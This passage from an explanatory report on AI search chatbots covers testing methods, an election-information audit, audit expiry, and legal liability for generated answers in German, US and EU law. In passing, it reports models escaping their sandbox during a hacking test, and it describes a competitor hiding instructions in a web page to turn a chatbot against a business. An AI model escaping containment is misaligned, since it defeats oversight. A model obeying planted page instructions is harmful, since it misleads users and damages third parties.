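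Cutting off the network prevents online leaks, but it also means testers can't test live search. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when models taking a hacking test escaped from their sandbox.

Continuous monitoring repeats the test regularly as the web changes. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its audits test false claims in the month when they are spreading, because models begin to cite corrections once these appear. Testing the same claims six months later would probably give a better score and miss the period when users most needed accurate answers. But if the claims change every month, a rise in the error rate may mean that the chatbots got worse or that the new claims were harder. Repeating some of the same questions each time would help show which.

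For most safety questions, a frozen test and a live one work best together. Testers can put outdated articles, planted falsehoods and hidden instructions into a frozen collection and measure how the model handles each. The results should hold as long as the model and its settings stay the same. Testers need to repeat the live test, which measures how often real searches return such pages. If the live score drops while the frozen score holds steady, the likely cause is a change in the search engine or the web, so retraining the model may not be the best remedy.

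### Testing the product that people use

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions that voters ask. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

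The American broadcaster NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic objected that the researchers had used its developer interface for part of the work, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the NPR story.

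Both statements could be true. Missing safeguards would matter more when a user asks for a candidate recommendation than when a user asks for a registration deadline, where search quality matters most. But the developer interface and the consumer product can also search differently. When Encarnación and colleagues compared the two for ChatGPT, only 4% of the cited addresses matched. The nonprofit didn't state in its announcement which interface the researchers used for each product, so a reader can't tell whether the one-in-three figure reflects what a voter using Claude's website would have seen. Publishing a comparison of the two interfaces with the results would have settled most of the dispute.

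The products also changed around the time of the test. Anthropic said it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website to improve how Claude responds to requests for voting advice. Those instructions apply to the website, so a test through the developer interface could miss the change. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

The mix of sources also changed. Over the whole study up to late October, the products cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites (6% and 4.6% of citations). In October alone, they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. A political bias test run in the summer would therefore have covered answers based on a noticeably different mix of sources than in October, even if no developer had retrained a model.

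### How audit results expire

Some laws treat a test result as valid for a fixed period. New York City requires employers that use AI in hiring to commission an independent bias audit, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) investigated whether a result stays valid that long when a company rents its model from a provider.

In the study, language models acted as venture capital investors. Each model read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each experiment while the founder's name and university varied, so a consistent difference in funding would indicate bias. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

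Within a year, the providers had retired two of the four models in the first round and withdrawn a third from the interface that Facchini used. The fourth kept its name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias, and its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. But those founders received more money in every run with every model, so an auditor could have relied on the direction of the bias a year later, though not on its size.

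Providers' documents promised between zero and six months' notice of model changes, which is less than the year for which an audit is valid in New York. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider had not given the notice it promised. The paper recommends that providers state the exact model version with every response and that a change of model trigger a new audit.

These measures would help with systems that retrieve sources, but they would not be enough. Facchini's models read the same pitch every time and did not search the web. If an investment system looked up each founder online, a new article or a change in the search ranking could alter its decisions while the model version stayed the same, and no provider could give notice of such a change. An operator would need to repeat the frozen test whenever the model changes and the live test on a schedule.

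How often to repeat the live test depends on how quickly the sources change and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A chatbot that answers from a company's manuals may need a new test only after the company edits them. During an election campaign, a month between tests may be too long.

### Reporting results with and without search

A reader can't judge whether a safety result applies to a browsing model unless the developer reports whether search was on. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, does this for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of ability that the company ran once without tools and once with web search and other tools. The card also reports that 99.64% of responses to single harmful requests were harmless. It gives separate figures for seven languages and for a mode in which the model reasons for longer, but not for responses with and without search.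 Since several models refuse less often after reading relevant pages, comparing results with and without search could be more informative than some of the comparisons the card includes.

Other developers and researchers also leave out information that readers need. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 21 documents from seven organisations and 20 research papers about testing. Only 13% of these 41 documents reported how much effort the testers had allowed the model, such as the number of attempts, and none addressed all five of the study's types of contamination. The coders often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the 13% is a rough figure.

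Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short form to each published score, with "unknown" allowed as an entry. For a retrieving system, the form would also need the date, the interface, the search settings and any blocked sites. Publishing the traces would let others look for contamination, as Han and colleagues did with their logs. But traces can contain the test's questions and answers, which later models may find if the traces are on the open web. Giving auditors the traces on request instead avoids most of that risk.

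## Who is legally responsible for the answer

If a chatbot wrongly tells customers that a court fined Marrow Lane Roofing, the firm needs to know whom it can hold responsible. At least five parties contributed to the answer, and each could have done something to prevent the harm.

| Party | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| Author of a page | Checked the claim before publishing it, or corrected it later |
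| Search company | Ranked the page lower, or removed it after a complaint |
| Model developer | Trained the model to keep to its sources and report disagreements |
| Company that runs the chatbot | Chosen better sources, checked the answer against them, blocked the claim after a complaint |
| User | Asked a neutral question and opened the sources before acting |

One company can have several of these roles. Google runs the search index, develops the model and operates the product. A small business that rents both its model and its search tool controls very little of its chatbot's output.

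With a closed-book model, the first two parties largely drop out, because the firm could rarely trace the claim to a particular training document.

Courts also have to decide whose statement the model's answer is, and that depends on more than who could have prevented it. Two German courts decided this question differently within a week.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were two related publishing companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for their online shop. In January, those searches produced summaries that began by confirming the suspicion. One described the business as known for dubious practices. The summaries also claimed that it tricked customers into subscriptions, demanded money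 from people who had already paid, and kept changing its name to avoid being identified.

The summaries confused the publishers with other companies. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and it did not mention the publishers.

The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

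Google relied on earlier rulings by Germany's highest civil court. Under these, a search engine has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because it can't check every page it lists. The Munich court gave several reasons for treating AI Overviews differently:

- The summaries used their own wording and structure, and even advised readers what to do.
- They linked the publishers to the other companies, which none of the cited pages did.
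- Google alone controls the system that writes them.
- Google can check a summary against the pages behind it without contacting the pages' authors.
- People can find their way around the web without AI summaries, but not without search engines.

The court therefore treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Under German law, a court can order a person who causes this kind of harm to stop even if they were not at fault, so the publishers did not have to prove that Google had been careless.

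Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that someone who makes a false statement remains liable even if readers could discover the error. It compared the summaries to newspaper headlines, which German courts judge on their own when they make sense without the article. It added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The court's view of how people read the summaries seems realistic, since many users never open the sources.

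The ruling also covers claims that may have come from the web. Google submitted negative customer reviews to show that some of the accusations had a basis. The court held that Google had made these claims its own by rewording them, and that it had to show that such damaging claims were true. Reviews by unknown users were not enough. If other courts agree, an operator could be liable for turning an anonymous complaint about Marrow Lane Roofing into a plain statement of fact.

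However, the court refused to ban a statement that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false.

By the time of the ruling, Google was showing different summaries, including one with a warning not to confuse the business with a dubious company. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not made a binding promise to stop. Its system's answers also vary randomly, so Google could not rule out that the claims would appear again.

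The order is a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court applied the lower standard of proof used in urgent proceedings and did not award damages. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that the ruling was not final and that Google would appeal. Google called the case one of "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*.

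### The opposite view in Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume distributor's claim over the same Google feature. When users asked for cheap imitations of well-known perfumes, the summaries named the brands alongside their imitators. The distributor argued that Google was using its trademarks.

The Berlin court held that an ordinary user sees an AI summary as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. It also held that Google does not steer the summary's content, which depends on what other people have published.

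The outcomes differ partly because the cases involve different areas of law. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and the distributor did not base its case on false statements. But both courts had to decide whether Google presents the summaries as its own content, and they disagreed.

The Munich court's account is closer to how these systems work. Google designs the software that chooses, weighs and rewords the pages, even though nobody there picks the pages for a particular answer. A summary can also contain a claim that is on none of the pages. The Berlin court's description fits a summary that accurately repeats its sources much better than one that invents a connection.

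In an earlier German case, in September 2025, a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons about a medical summary because the summary, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false." But the judges thought a false summary could break competition law, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*.

### Defamation in the United States

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Some said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government body had ever sued the company. It sued Google for defamation in March 2025, one of at least six AI defamation cases in two years, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel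 Models* reports that, according to the complaint, none of the pages Google cited mentioned such a lawsuit.

A central legal question is whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act applies. This 1996 law protects websites from being treated as the publisher of "any information provided by another information content provider", so people usually can't sue a review site over a customer's review. But the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If Google's system created the claim about the attorney general, Google is arguably the content provider.

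The lawyer Baughman argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that Section 230 does not protect generated answers. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI Overviews from social media platforms, which show what other users have written.

The argument is weaker when an answer closely follows a page. If a forum post accuses Marrow Lane Roofing of fraud and the chatbot reports what the post says, the operator can argue that the information came from the post's author and that its system only selected and shortened it. Retrieval therefore gives American operators a possible defence that would be much harder for the developer of a closed-book model to use. The defence would do little against Wolf River if the cited pages did not mention a lawsuit.

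American claimants also have to prove fault, such as carelessness. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, Mark Walters. The judge gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings that it can be wrong, and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Wolf River's case looks stronger because its customers apparently believed what they read and cancelled. A company could still win in Munich and lose in the United States with the same evidence, because the Munich court did not require fault and did not accept that readers should have checked the answer.

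### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, which applies to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

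Web access was essential to the decision to designate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, recall making this argument in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access. In its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can respond by searching the web, among other ways. A closed-book chatbot with as many users would not fit the definition, because it does not search websites.

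Before the decision, it was disputed whether a service that writes answers counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it does, because "any format" can include a written answer. Its argument that ChatGPT is also an intermediary is less convincing, because it relies on ChatGPT storing users' feedback, which has little to do with who wrote the answer.

OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks the service poses to elections, public health, minors and fundamental rights, among other things. It must also pay for independent annual audits, publish a register of advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, is already using such access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Fines for breaking the DSA can reach 6% of a company's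 worldwide turnover.

January 2027 is the best-supported date for the deadline, though reports disagree. The Commission's announcement, as republished by a business association, gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", and law firms also give January. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, gave the end of November, but four months from the end of August could not end in November. PPC Land gave the end of December.

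It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Many answers involve no search, and the Commission does not appear to have separated the product's functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the rest of the chatbot may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. If it doesn't count, the duties could cover only the answers for which the model ran a search.

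The designation is compatible with the Munich ruling, because the Commission decided which duties apply to the whole service and the court decided who made a particular statement. The Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine, which the DSA counts as an intermediary. The Munich court held that AI summaries are the operator's own content and refused Google an intermediary's protection. A newspaper's website can similarly be the publisher of its articles and a host for its readers' comments.

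### The gap between two European laws

Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025), in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, argue that neither the DSA nor the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, fully covers AI search. The DSA mainly concerns content that users post, which a platform can take down. The AI Act is a product safety law focused on what companies do before release. A generated answer doesn't exist until someone asks a question, so there may be nothing to take down, and companies can't anticipate before release every page the system will read. Çetin and colleagues also find that different rules apply to AI search built into a search engine, such as Copilot in Bing, than to a separate chatbot, although people use both to find information.

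This criticism came nine months before ChatGPT's designation, which partly addresses it. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the DSA's risk assessments can cover everything from training data to how ChatGPT ranks and cites sources. But smaller AI search services remain outside the strictest rules, and the roofer cannot learn from a service-wide risk assessment whether one answer was unlawful.

The AI Act helps an individual victim even less. The Munich court found that the Act only lets victims complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any rights they have under other laws. The publishers won under ordinary German civil-law protections for reputation, which predate AI search.

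The AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess a person's credit. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

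Whether or not they are delayed, these duties would not help Marrow Lane Roofing, because a general chatbot that answers a homeowner's question is not normally a high-risk system. Even for high-risk systems, the Act gives little detail on what the logs must contain. It is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the database searched and the input that produced a match. For other high-risk systems, it does not explicitly require the logs to include a copy of the pages the model read.

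### Copyright in the pages a model reads

The author of a page may have a copyright claim even when the answer is correct. Training and retrieval both involve copying. A developer copies millions of articles to adjust a model's weights, and most of them have little visible effect on any one answer. A retrieving system copies a particular article for its content and may then give the reader its main points.

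This difference matters in American law, where the "fair use" defence depends partly on the purpose of the copying and on whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, although one stressed that the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of market harm. A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had considered retrieval separately in its report on AI training and concluded that it is less likely to count as a new, "transformative" use when the system summarises works such as news articles than when it links to them.

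Publishers made a similar argument against Cohere, an AI company whose product retrieved and summarised their articles. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed their claim to go ahead, including the part about summaries that did not copy the articles word for word. The judge decided only that the claim was plausible, so the ruling does not establish that such summaries are unlawful.

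Other disputes over retrieved news have involved different legal questions. An August 2025 ruling in Dow Jones's lawsuit against Perplexity decided whether a New York court could hear the case. A month later, Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, sued Google under competition law over AI Overviews.

Operators also have good arguments, including that copyright does not protect facts. A chatbot can therefore report that a court cleared Marrow Lane Roofing even if it learned this from a newspaper. The copyright risk grows as the answer copies more of the article's wording, selection and structure, and gives readers less reason to open the link.

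A closed-book model can also face copyright claims. In a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights organisation, the Munich Regional Court held that the legal exception OpenAI relied on does not cover texts that a model has memorised, or their reproduction in its answers. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* notes that the ruling was not final. When a system retrieves an article, the publisher can often identify it from the citation, and the operator can stop using the article or buy a licence. Removing a memorised text from a model's weights is much harder.

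### Where responsibility is clearer and where it spreads

Responsibility is clearest when the answer contains a claim that appears in none of the retrieved pages. The pages' authors can truthfully say they never wrote it, and anyone with copies of the pages can confirm it. The Munich court gave this as a reason for holding Google liable, since the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue.

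UTS (2026) describes a more extreme example from Australia. A newspaper gave the usual credit to the graphic designer who illustrated its story about a child's murder, and Google's AI summary then identified the designer as the alleged murderer. The article was accurate, so the error arose entirely in the summary.

When the chatbot accurately repeats a falsehood, responsibility is shared more widely, among the falsehood's author, the search company that ranked it, and the operator that presented it to the homeowner as an answer. The author seems most to blame but may be anonymous or in another country, so the roofer may be able to sue only the operator. The operator might be liable under the Munich court's reasoning but protected by Section 230 in the United States.

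Hidden instructions spread responsibility across more parties, because the person most at fault has tried to go unnoticed. If a competitor hides an instruction in a page that makes the chatbot warn customers away from the roofer, the operator is also a victim. But the operator chose to let the model read untrusted pages and is better placed than the roofer to detect the instruction.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when a chatbot combines several companies' products. A local newspaper may offer readers a chatbot that uses one company's model and another company's search engine. If each blames the others, the roofer would have to investigate three systems before making a claim. It would be fairer to hold the newspaper responsible first, since it offered the chatbot to readers, and let it recover its costs from its suppliers by contract. This could be hard on small operators whose suppliers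 refuse to accept any liability.

Complaints can also change who is responsible. The Munich court considered whether an operator's duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. An operator of a retrieval system has little excuse for inaction after a complaint, since it can compare the answer with the retrieved pages and block a bad source the same day.

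The outcome of the cases in between may depend on records. The publishers proved what Google had displayed with copies of the summaries attached to emails and a printout of a results page, so a victim does not need a full trace to start a legal claim. The operator may need a full trace more than the victim does, because in Munich Google had to show that the damaging statements were true. An operator that has deleted the pages its model read will find it hard to show where a statement came from or that the operator had checked it.
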